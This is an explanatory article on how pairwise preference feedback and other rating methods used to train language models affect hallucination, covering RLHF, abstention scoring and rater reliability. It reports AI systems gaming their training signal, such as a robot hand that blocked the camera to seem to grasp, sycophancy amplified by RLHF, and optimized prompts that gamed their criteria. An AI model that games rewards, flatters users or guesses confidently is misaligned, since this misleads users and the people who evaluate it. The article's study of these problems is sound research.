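# Pairwise preference feedback and hallucination in language models

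## What comparison feedback is and what counts as a hallucination

Comparison feedback is a way of training a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. A person, called a rater, reads two of the model's answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developers then adjust the model so that answers like the preferred one become more likely. Each recorded choice is called a comparison, or pairwise preference. Raters may be paid workers or ordinary users of the product. The best-known form of the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described RLHF as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude.

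Developers hope that this training will reduce hallucinations, which are plausible false statements that language models present as fact. Sometimes it does, but it can also increase them, because raters pick the answer that seems better and a false answer can seem very good.

### From predicting words to answering questions

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. It writes by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers tune the probabilities by running the model over an enormous quantity of writing and correcting it slightly after each poor prediction. Pretraining doesn't label sentences as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so the model has only examples of fluent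 language to learn from.

That alone is enough to produce false statements. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on the errors of a pretrained model that holds even when every sentence in the training text is true. Large models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays have no pattern to learn. In the simplified setting of their proof, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about a fifth of birthday facts. Models seldom get capital cities wrong, because these appear often in the text.

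A pretrained model is also a poor assistant, since it may continue a question with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by training the model to imitate good answers that people have written to sample prompts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that brought the method to general-purpose assistants. But in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) objected that the imitation objective does not distinguish important errors, such as making up a fact, from unimportant ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym.

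Preference training usually comes after these two stages. Unlike them, it uses judgements of the model's own answers, including the bad ones.

### One question through the loop

Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek's model gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots said it didn't know.

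Suppose a developer samples two answers to the same question from a model that has just finished supervised fine-tuning. The answers can differ greatly because the model picks its words partly by chance. In the first, the model expands the abbreviation as "Polynomial Gaussian" and adds a helpful-looking sentence about its use in statistics. In the second, the model says it does not know the abbreviation and asks where the user came across it.

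A rater who has never heard of PGGB and has forty more pairs to judge before lunch picks the first answer because it at least answers the question. The developer adds this choice to many thousands of others and trains a second model, called the reward model, on them. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which is higher for answers that raters are more likely to prefer. The language model then writes new answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of answers like those that scored well. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model, called the KL penalty, keeps the text from degenerating into odd phrases that happen to score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later alternative, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

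A single choice changes almost nothing, but if raters make the same kind of choice often enough, the reward model scores confident expansions above admissions of ignorance. The updated model then becomes more likely to answer the PGGB question with an expansion, perhaps one that no rater has seen. If the raters had looked up the expansions and picked the second answer, the same procedure would have made the model more likely to admit ignorance.

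The developer can then sample answers from the updated model, collect new comparisons and repeat the process. Ouyang and colleagues, however, took most of their comparisons from the supervised models and only some from later versions. They also asked raters to rank four to nine answers at a time, which is quicker than showing them in pairs because a single ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons.

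### Why choices, and where the method came from

The usual argument for comparisons is that telling a good answer from a bad one is easier than writing a good one. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, calls it far easier for both people and AI models. Choosing between answers is also easier than scoring them. Two raters may give the same answer seven and five out of ten, and one rater's scoring may drift over an afternoon.

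Both arguments go back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train software on tasks that people can recognise when done well but cannot necessarily demonstrate. Earlier researchers had already trained systems on human ratings and rankings. Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to the large neural networks of the day and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Raters watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds over each pair. The researchers reported that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. In tests with simulated feedback, training on comparisons worked much better than training on scores for the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better for the Atari games.

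According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices that a person made in less than an hour. The researchers then spent two hours writing a scoring rule by hand and got a less elegant flip.

Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) extended comparison feedback to language. OpenAI researchers had raters pick the best of four summaries and trained a model on 60,000 such choices. The model copied whole sentences 98% of the time on news articles and 71% of the time on Reddit posts. Copying kept it accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 29 of the news summaries and 26 of the Reddit summaries stated only what the source supported, compared with 6 of each for the model before any fine-tuning. The researchers also ran the same preference training on a model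 that had already been through supervised fine-tuning and copied far less. Its accuracy hardly changed, rising from 19 to 20 of 30 summaries on news and from 8 to 11 of 30 on Reddit. With samples this small, those differences may be noise.

Raters preferred the copying model's summaries to the human-written ones 84% of the time on news and 96% of the time on Reddit. The researchers took this as a warning sign, because they suspected that some raters were mainly checking for copying, which is quick to check.

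Stiennon and colleagues responded by working much more closely with their raters. They answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often raters agreed with the researchers, which was 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Using about 65,000 comparisons, they trained summarizers that raters preferred to models ten times the size trained by imitation alone. Raters also rated the new summaries more accurate, though the largest gain was in how much of the original post they covered.

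In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues used the procedure to train InstructGPT on whatever tasks customers asked for. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the input, such as summarization, they found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers, against 41% for GPT-3, the pretrained model they had started from. GPT-3 had been through neither supervised fine-tuning nor preference training, so the drop is the combined effect of both stages. The figures therefore can't show that RLHF halves hallucination, though people often quote them as evidence that it does.

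### Two kinds of hallucination

The InstructGPT figures concern one kind of hallucination, in which the model contradicts or adds to a text it was given, such as by swapping two people's names in a summary. In the other kind, which doesn't require a supplied text, the model makes a false statement about the world, as the three chatbots did with PGGB. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) calls the first kind faithfulness hallucination and the second factuality hallucination.

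An answer can be true without being faithful to its source, and vice versa. *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a document which states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a model is asked where the Games were according to the document and answers "Paris", it has the facts right but has still hallucinated, because it has departed from the source. A rater will approve of that answer if they judge it from general knowledge, but not if they read the document.

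Bang and colleagues set a different limit on what counts as a hallucination. They define it as a statement inconsistent with either the supplied text or the model's training data. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked at the end of 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held, and answers Tokyo. The answer is false, but it matches what the model learned, so they class it as a failure of factuality and not as a hallucination. They separate the two because the remedies differ. An out-of-date model needs newer information, whereas a model that describes a non-existent Hong Kong bookshop (another of their examples) has to be kept from making things up.

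The wider definition of hallucination is more useful for training on comparisons. It covers any plausible statement presented as fact that is false or unsupported by the source the model was given. Raters see the answer and perhaps the source document, but never the training data, so they cannot tell an outdated fact from an invented one, and either one misinforms the user.

The choice of definition "directly shapes what a benchmark measures" (*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, 2026), so comparing published results requires checking which definition each one uses. The word "extrinsic" is especially easy to misread. In the 2025 survey, an extrinsic hallucination adds material that nobody can verify against the source, while in *HalluLens* it is a statement inconsistent with the training data.

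### Abstention and sycophancy

An abstention is an answer in which the model admits that it does not know. It contains no false claim, so it is not a hallucination, but it is not a correct answer either, and counting it as either one is misleading. OpenAI published an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its older o4-mini model answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model looks slightly better on accuracy alone, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

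A model that declines every question never hallucinates, but it is useless. Bang and colleagues therefore test for both hallucination and unnecessary refusal. They use one set of questions drawn from Wikipedia, which an ideal model should be able to answer, and another about things that do not exist, which it should decline.

Sycophancy is agreement with a user's stated or implied belief even when the belief is false. If a user writes that PGGB is surely an investment fund and the model agrees, the answer is both sycophantic and a hallucination, and the two overlap often enough that people confuse them. They differ in what drives the answer. A sycophantic model would have agreed just as readily if the user had suggested a type of battery, but a model can also invent an expansion for a user who expressed no opinion. Comparison feedback is a plausible cause of sycophancy because people tend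 to like being agreed with. Casper and colleagues note that pretrained models show the same behaviour and that RLHF can amplify it in some cases, but they leave open how much of it RLHF causes.

### What a comparison records

A comparison consists of a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer the rater preferred. If both answers are false, the rater still picks one, and Lambert observes that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. A comparison provides information about truth when the rater can tell the true answer from the false one and chooses on that basis.

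Raters may fail at the first of these. In one of the 2017 experiments, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI fixed the problem without changing the learning method, by adding thick white lines to the picture to help evaluators judge depth. False statements in text can be just as hard to spot. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. They add that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, and that raters may reward the confidence.

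Raters may also notice an error and choose the answer anyway, because something else about it matters more to them or because their instructions tell them to. During training, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness when it conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness. They asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only for the final evaluations.

By 2026, human choices are one of several sources of training signal. An AI judge, a language model that compares or scores answers in place of a person, can produce comparisons far more cheaply, and Lambert reports that many newcomers to RLHF use AI feedback or ready-made reward models and collect no human data. In mathematics and some other fields, a verifier can pick the preferred answer and the rejected one. A verifier is a program or model that checks an answer against a known solution or a set of tests. Developers can also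 reward the checked answer directly, without a comparison. Both methods replace a rater's impression with the result of a check, but they work only for questions that somebody has found a way to check. An AI judge has the same difficulty as a human rater, because it has to recognize that "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" is made up.

The leading developers mostly do not disclose how they combine these sources. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He adds that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model together with all of its human preference data and an account of how they collected it.

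## Choosing between preferences, correctness labels and written comments

A developer can ask a rater to pick the better of two answers, give a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, mark it as factually right or wrong, correct a false passage, or write a comment. Some of these tasks take much longer than others, and some need a rater who knows the subject.

The PGGB question is a good test case because it has a true answer. PGGB stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain, a membership body for people who work in film and television. Kalai and colleagues illustrate their argument with this expansion, a made-up one and "I don't know." Suppose a developer samples a model repeatedly and gets all three. One answer gives the Guild's name in a single line. Another gives "Perfect Guard Group Buy" and pleasantly explains how group buying lowers prices. The third is "I don't know."

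### What each form records

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a comparison as having three possible results: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they are equal. A rater who looks up PGGB will probably rank the Production Guild answer first, the admission of ignorance second and the group-buy answer last, while one who doesn't may put the group-buy answer first and the admission last. Both rankings are recorded in the same way, so the developer can't tell which rater knew the answer.

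A rater who has to choose between two false expansions must still prefer one of them. Allowing ties helps only if the rater notices that both are wrong. Developers often also ask raters how much better the preferred answer is, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions early projects that used an eight-point scale for this. But a rater can strongly prefer a false answer, so the strength of the preference doesn't show whether the answer is correct.

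With a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the rater judges one answer at a time and can reject both false expansions. But the rater is still recording approval. The Production Guild and the group buy can both get a thumbs-up, and the admission of ignorance can get a thumbs-down from a user who just wanted an answer. Users also approve of flattery, and OpenAI named thumbs data as a likely contributor to the sycophantic GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025. Ratings can also be converted back into comparisons. The textbook describes a simple way to do this, which pairs the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. If every answer to the prompt was false, the preferred answer in the pair is false too.

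A correctness label separates the Production Guild from the group buy, regardless of which reads better. To apply it, someone has to know or find the answer, or the developer needs a verifier that can. The label doesn't measure clarity, so a true answer gets the same mark whether it takes one line or is buried in six paragraphs. It also works poorly for long answers. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), a small model wrote biographies that typically contained 30 separate claims, about nine of them correct. Marking a whole biography "wrong" would be accurate, but it wouldn't show which nine claims to keep. An admission of ignorance is neither right nor wrong, so the developer has to decide how to score it, and that decision matters a great deal.

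Raters can mark a passage to show where the error is, and can also correct it. In the PGGB example, the rater would cross out "Perfect Guard Group Buy" and the sentence about prices and write in the Production Guild. This takes longer than clicking, and the correction can do harm if the fact is new to the model. Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that training a model on facts it had not already learned can make it hallucinate more. A model that has never come across the Production Guild may learn from the correction to expand unfamiliar abbreviations with confidence, so "I don't know" might be a better replacement.

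A written comment can contain almost any kind of feedback. "That's the film industry body" supplies the answer, "I think you made that up" only identifies the problem, and "Nope" amounts to a thumbs-down. A rater can also explain that an answer is true but hard to follow, which no label for truth or approval can record. But the usual training methods need a number or a ranking, so a person or a model has to convert the comment first. Comments can also be wrong, just as choices can.

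### Two meanings of "qualitative feedback"

People use "qualitative feedback" to mean either a judgement of an answer's overall quality or feedback in words. A preference for the better answer overall fits only the first meaning because it contains no words, and the comment "the date is wrong" fits only the second because it concerns a single fact.

Overall judgements mix truth with other qualities. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) includes a scoring guide for AI judges that combines five considerations in one helpfulness score: correctness and completeness, clarity, following instructions, relevance, and the level of detail and creativity. Hallucination appears by name only under the last consideration, where the judge should look for creativity without hallucination. The group buy answer would do well on clarity, relevance and detail, so even a judge who doubted the expansion could give it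 a respectable score.

An overall quality score can give little weight to truth. Chen and colleagues had an AI judge rate an answer for overall quality out of ten, and when they corrected the answer's factual error, the score rose by only 0.1. This is a single example chosen to make a point, but a model trained on this judge's scores would have gained almost nothing from getting that fact right. A developer who wants to measure factual accuracy should have it rated separately.

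Written comments record the reason for a judgement, but that reason can be lost when the developer converts the comments into ratings. *What Is Missing* (Stranges and Yang, 2026) proposes one conversion method. A person or an AI judge writes down what an answer lacks. Software then turns the answer and the comment into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculates a rating from how similar the two lists are. Stranges and Yang report fewer ties than with ordinary numerical ratings. The method's main advantage is that the developer can read the comment behind any odd rating. However, the rating alone does not show whether the answer lacked a fact or a friendlier tone, and similarity of meaning does not measure whether the answer is true.

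Comments can also be useful without any training. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) uses both preferences and comments to improve prompts, the instructions that developers write for a model. An AI judge compares the outputs of two prompts, picks the better one and explains what was wrong with the other. A second model then uses the explanation to rewrite the losing prompt. On six of nine reasoning tasks, this worked almost as well without known answers as with them. But on an instruction-following test, a separate AI judge classed 37% of the resulting prompts as attempts to game the criteria, compared with 86% for a competing method.

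### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A correctness label records whether an answer is right, which a comparison can miss, but it can still encourage hallucination if "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues made this argument in an OpenAI preprint in September 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026.

Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. A model with a 20% chance of guessing an answer correctly therefore earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". Even a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. The preprint states formally that abstaining is never the best response under this grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

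Now suppose a wrong answer loses three points. The same guess, with a 20% chance of earning one point, averages 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points, so the model does better to abstain. If its chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 75%.

A developer can choose any confidence threshold *t* by setting the penalty for a wrong answer to *t*/(1 − *t*). Answering then scores better on average than abstaining only when confidence is above *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The preprint misprints the penalty for 75% as 2, and the *Nature* version corrects it.) Kalai and colleagues point out that partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as a penalty. If a right answer gets one point, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer zero, guessing scores better on average than abstaining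 only when confidence is above 75%.

The penalty can reverse the ranking of models. In OpenAI's published SimpleQA results, o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it scores lower once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04 points. At a penalty of 3, o4-mini averages about −2.0 points per question and gpt-5-thinking-mini about −0.6, so both would have scored higher by declining every question. However, neither model was given information about a penalty during the test.

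Telling models the penalty for wrong answers helps only somewhat. Kalai and colleagues added the scoring rule to each SimpleQA question for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were leading models in late 2025. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

The argument concerns tests, which OpenAI accepts do not directly cause hallucinations. But developers choose their data, methods and models partly by test scores, so a change that makes a model more honest can appear to make it worse. In another experiment, Kalai and colleagues had each of the four models answer every question twice and abstain if its answers differed. This reduced both errors and the share of right answers, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the same kind of double-checking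 improved every model's score at every penalty.

Nine of the ten popular tests the preprint examines use right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores answers from 1 to 10 for quality. Kalai and colleagues suspect that "I don't know" may score lower there than a fair answer containing hallucinations. Comparison feedback carries the same risk. It can be worse than right-or-wrong grading, which scores a wrong guess the same as an abstention, because a rater who can't spot the error may prefer the wrong guess.

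### A yes-or-no reward that does not pay for guessing

When a developer uses correctness labels as the training reward and scores wrong answers the same as abstentions, a model can raise its expected score by guessing instead of abstaining. In *KARL* (2026), training with one point for a right answer and none for anything else made a small model more accurate, but it also eliminated the model's abstentions and left it with a high hallucination rate.

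A yes-or-no reward encourages guessing if it scores abstentions the same as errors, but it can score them differently. Chen and colleagues give 1 for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. A guess with a 20% chance of being correct still earns 0.2 on average, but "I don't know" now always earns 1.

That seems to create the opposite problem. Abstaining now gets at least as high a reward as answering on every question, so the reward alone would push the model towards answering nothing. Chen and colleagues rely on the KL penalty to prevent this. They start from a model that rarely abstains, so each switch to "I don't know" increases the penalty for departing from its starting behaviour. On a question that the model gets right 95% of the time, abstaining would raise the average reward by only 0.05, which may not outweigh the added penalty. On a question it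 gets right 20% of the time, abstaining would raise the average reward by 0.8.

In their runs, the trained model mostly abstained where it would otherwise have been wrong, and its wrong answers to short questions fell by more than half. For longer texts, the reward was 1 if a verifier found nothing in the answer that contradicted a set of retrieved documents. With a weak KL penalty, however, the model learned to write short, uninformative answers, which seldom contradict anything.

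Partial credit lies between the two schemes. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate credit for "I don't know" can substantially reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. The developer sets the penalty for an error explicitly when using partial credit, whereas raters comparing answers set it each time they choose between a guess and an abstention, usually without realizing it.

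### When comments fix the answer but the judge misses it

Written comments avoid the scoring problem, but a model may not be able to use them. Earlier research suggested that the comments people make in ordinary chats were too noisy to help much. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this and concluded that the comments were useful and that the problem lay with the AI judges evaluating the results.

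The researchers began with 500 difficult requests, mostly in mathematics and programming, and answers from a strong OpenAI model. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then made four flawed versions of each answer, 2,000 in total. One reversed a cause and its effect, one removed a crucial detail, one swapped a name or number, and one inverted a piece of logic. Gemini also wrote a short complaint about each error in the style of an impatient user. For a more realistic test, the researchers took 1,000 cases of negative feedback from real conversations. They tried to leave out feedback that reflected personal taste, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and only later mentions wanting a vegan one.

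Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B each revised the flawed answers twice, once with the complaint and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked each revision against the complaint to see whether the problem was gone. Separately, it compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint and picked the better one or declared a tie.

| Errors and revising model | Fixed without complaint | Fixed with complaint | Judge preferred revision without complaint | Judge preferred revision with complaint |
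|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 37.8% | 27.2% |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 34.3% | 51.2% |
| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 55.4% | 32.5% |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 51.8% | 35.0% |

The complaints helped in all four settings, but the judge preferred the revisions made without the complaint in three of them. The exception was Qwen3-8B on planted errors. For that setting, the paper's text gives lower rates (42.7% and 77.9%) than its tables, but the gain is similar.

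A judge can reasonably prefer the uninformed revision if both revisions fixed the problem and the uninformed one is better written. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked at cases where only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem. On planted errors, the judge picked the fixed answer 81% of the time for Qwen3-8B and 55% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash. On real complaints, the figures were 54% and 34%.

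The judge could usually recognize an error when it was almost the only difference between two answers. It chose the original answers over the versions containing planted errors at least 96% of the time. But the revisions differed in many ways at once, and those made without a complaint contained proportionally more changes of tone, length and layout, which seem to have influenced the judge. Errors that Gemini 3 Flash couldn't fix without help also seem to have been hard for the judge to recognize, even though the judge was a stronger model.

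More detailed complaints helped more. On a smaller set of planted errors, complaints that only identified the problem raised Qwen3-8B's fix rate by 16.7 percentage points, about half the gain from complaints that explained the solution. Telling the model only that it was wrong, which is all a thumbs-down conveys, added 10.3 points. The same complaint added only about 3 points for Gemini 3 Flash, and it lowered that model's fix rate by 5 points on errors that reversed cause and effect.

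The study's results are less reliable for real complaints than for planted errors. People who checked a sample of the judge's "fixed" verdicts agreed with it well on planted errors, with a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On real complaints the kappa was only 0.24, so the 34% figure depends on uncertain verdicts about which answers were fixed. The planted errors have a different weakness, because the model that wrote each complaint knew exactly what was wrong, and real users often don't. The researchers didn't train a model on the feedback, but they expect the same bias to appear in training. This is plausible because an AI judge that supplied the comparisons would often mark the corrected answer as the loser.

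### Correcting the false passage

If written comments are too imprecise and a choice between answers is not detailed enough, raters can correct the answer themselves. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *RLHF-V* for a model that describes images. At the time, raters usually ranked whole descriptions. Yu and colleagues objected that raters might have no clear favourite if one description got the objects right but their positions wrong and another did the reverse. Even a clearly better description might still contain an error, such as the wrong time for a clock in the picture.

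Yu and colleagues had raters rewrite only the false parts of about 1,400 answers, changing two or three passages in each. They paired each corrected answer with its original and marked the corrected one as preferred. Because the two were otherwise identical, the model could learn little from the pair except the corrections. They trained it with a form of DPO that gave the corrected words five times the weight of the others.

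On a hand-checked test of 146 image questions, the share of answers containing any hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. The paper's headline figure, a 34.8% reduction, covers only hallucinated objects. Corrections account for only part of the wider drop, because additional training on human-labelled questions about images had already lowered the rate to 65.1% before the model saw any corrections. That training did not reduce hallucinated objects. The special weighting contributed little, since ordinary DPO on the same corrections reached 57.5%.

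The model hallucinated about as often after training on 200 corrections as it did after training on about 2,200 ordinary rankings. The rankings came from another project, so the form of feedback was not the only difference. The same team later applied the method to a stronger model, OmniLMM-12B, and reported that only 4.5% of the objects it mentioned in a standard test were hallucinated. They also planned to replace human corrections with judgements from more reliable models.

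Image description suits this method unusually well because the rater can look at the picture and see whether a detail in the description, such as a second dog, is really there. Raters can also check a summary against a source shown beside it, but for PGGB they have to leave the page and search. The choice among preferences, correctness labels and written comments therefore depends heavily on what the rater can check.

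| Form of feedback | What it leaves out | When it suits the task |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Whether either answer is true | Tone, clarity and usefulness; facts only if raters can check them |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The reason for the verdict | Finding weak spots in a live product cheaply |
| Correctness label, abstention scored as an error | Clarity, and the value of admitting ignorance | Tasks where a guess does no harm, such as practice problems with known solutions |
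| Correctness label, abstention scored separately | Clarity, and which part of a long answer is wrong | Short factual questions with answers that someone or something can check |
| Marked or corrected passage | Which of two sound answers people would prefer | Summaries and image descriptions, with the source in front of the rater |
| Written comment | A score that training can use directly | Revising answers and diagnosing errors, with a separate check that the revision fixed the problem |

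## Collecting comparisons from users and paid raters

Before rating begins, the developer decides on the questions, the answers, the instructions and the time allowed, all of which affect how well a rater can check an answer. InstructGPT is a useful example because Ouyang and colleagues published their prompt sources, hiring tests and long extracts from their instructions.

### From prompt to ranking

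The developer begins by choosing prompts. Ouyang and colleagues needed the kind of instructions people would give an assistant, but few customers were sending those to GPT-3, so contractors wrote the first ones. Later prompts came mostly from customers trying early InstructGPT models on OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experimenting with models. A recurring notice there warned them that OpenAI might train on their text. The researchers removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from any one user and filtered out personal information. The comparison set had about 33,000 prompts, four-fifths of them from customers.

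Nearly half of the InstructGPT prompts (45.6%) asked the model to write something, such as a story. Only 12.4% were open questions like "Who built the statue of liberty?", and 4.2% asked for summaries. Stories have few facts to get wrong, so a large set of comparisons may contain little information about truth. A developer who wants fewer hallucinations should count the factual prompts separately and add more of the kinds the model gets wrong. InstructGPT sometimes went along with questions based on a false premise, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because few of their training prompts contained one.

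The developer then samples two or more answers to each prompt. If the model answers a certain question correctly 20% of the time, two sampled answers will include exactly one correct answer only 32% of the time, and usually both will be wrong. With nine answers, the chance that at least one is correct rises to 87%. But the rater has to check all nine, and a single misjudgement does more damage because a false answer ranked first wins eight comparisons.

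Before showing the answers, the developer hides which model wrote each one and shuffles their order. A rater who knows that one answer comes from the newer model may favour it, and position also affects choices more than people realise. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a 1970s experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and none mentioned its position as a reason. Shuffling doesn't remove this bias, but over many comparisons it keeps the bias from favouring one model.

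InstructGPT's raters first scored each answer on its own from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it contained a hallucination. Then they ranked all the answers. The reward model learned only from the rankings, so a rater could flag a hallucination in an answer and still teach the reward model to prefer that answer by ranking it first.

How often that happens depends on the instructions, which prioritized helpfulness for the training data and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only for the final evaluations. The evaluation instructions allowed an exception if one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about a high-stakes subject like medicine or law. A rater who had looked up PGGB should have ranked "I don't know" above "Perfect Guard Group Buy" under the evaluation instructions. When labeling training data,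 the same rater would have had to decide whether an answer that didn't expand the abbreviation was helpful at all.

Instructions to raters can also have too strong an effect. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to reward humility about uncertain matters, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions with one fairly clear answer.

### Ties and "cannot tell"

Ouyang and colleagues encouraged raters to mark answers of similar quality as tied, and dropped the ties before training the reward model. But a tie can mean that the two answers are equally good, or that the rater doesn't know which is right. A separate "cannot tell" option distinguishes these cases, so the developer can send the pairs that raters couldn't judge to someone who knows the subject.

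InstructGPT's raters could skip a task if the request was very unclear, and they generally skipped tasks they lacked the expertise to judge. Skipping avoids bad guesses, but it also removes difficult questions from the data, which are often the ones models hallucinate on.

Forcing raters to choose is also risky. Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 public comparisons after reversing 30% of them. The models were largely unaffected when the reversed comparisons were the clearest choices, but learned almost nothing when they were the closest ones. A rater who guesses on close pairs would get only about half of them wrong, so the damage in practice should be smaller, though close pairs are where raters are most likely to guess.

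### Why agreement does not prove accuracy

Developers usually check the quality of comparisons by giving some of them to more than one rater. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired from the same vendors without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. These rates are respectable for such varied tasks, but they don't measure how often the raters were right.

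In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs, each pair contains one true and one false answer. The true answer is better written in 70 pairs, and the false answer is better written in the other 30. Three raters who always choose the better-written answer without looking anything up will agree on every pair, but will choose the true answer in only 70.

Three other raters look up each answer separately. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Each is more accurate than anyone on the first team, and a majority vote among the three would be right about 90% of the time. But a developer who looked only at agreement would drop this team and keep the first one.

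The same arithmetic applies to InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement rate. If every pair had one right answer and the raters made independent mistakes, two raters would agree that often whether they were each right about 84% of the time or each wrong about 84% of the time.

Hiring more raters helps with independent mistakes, but not with those that everyone makes for the same reason. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this argument about stress. If distressing work pushes raters' judgements in one direction over a long period, averaging won't remove the shift and the reward model can learn it. They present this as a hypothesis, without an experiment, but the statistical point holds for any shared influence, such as a deadline that leaves raters no time to look things up.

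Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor judge most comparisons because of cost, so they could rarely take a majority vote and relied on choosing good raters instead. They hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They first tested whether candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers as the researchers did, looking for roughly 75% agreement. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate requests and said which groups' sensitivities they could recognise. None of this directly tested whether a candidate could catch a false statement.

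### Paid raters, product users and public sites

Paid raters are the easiest to organise. A developer can train them, test them and pay them to spend ten minutes looking something up. But they usually judge answers to someone else's question. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who sees only the prompt may misunderstand what the user wanted.

Some chatbots occasionally show a user two answers and ask which is better. The user knows what the question meant and can sometimes test the answers, for example by running code or comparing a summary with their own contract. But someone who asks what PGGB stands for presumably doesn't know, and the developer can't realistically require them to find out before choosing. Users who can check may not do so. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports that some people searching for information with a chatbot always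 checked its answers and others never did, although everyone had access to fact-checking tools. If a product records both groups' choices in the same way, the developer can't tell which choices followed a check.

Public comparison sites collect choices from volunteers. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in 2023 and later renamed LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and it combines the votes into a ranking of models. The option to reject both answers helps with factual questions only when the visitor spots the errors. The ranking counts votes from a film producer who asks about PGGB and can judge the facts, and also from a curious student who will probably vote on how the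 answers read.

| Setting | Who writes the prompt | Who can check the facts | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|---|
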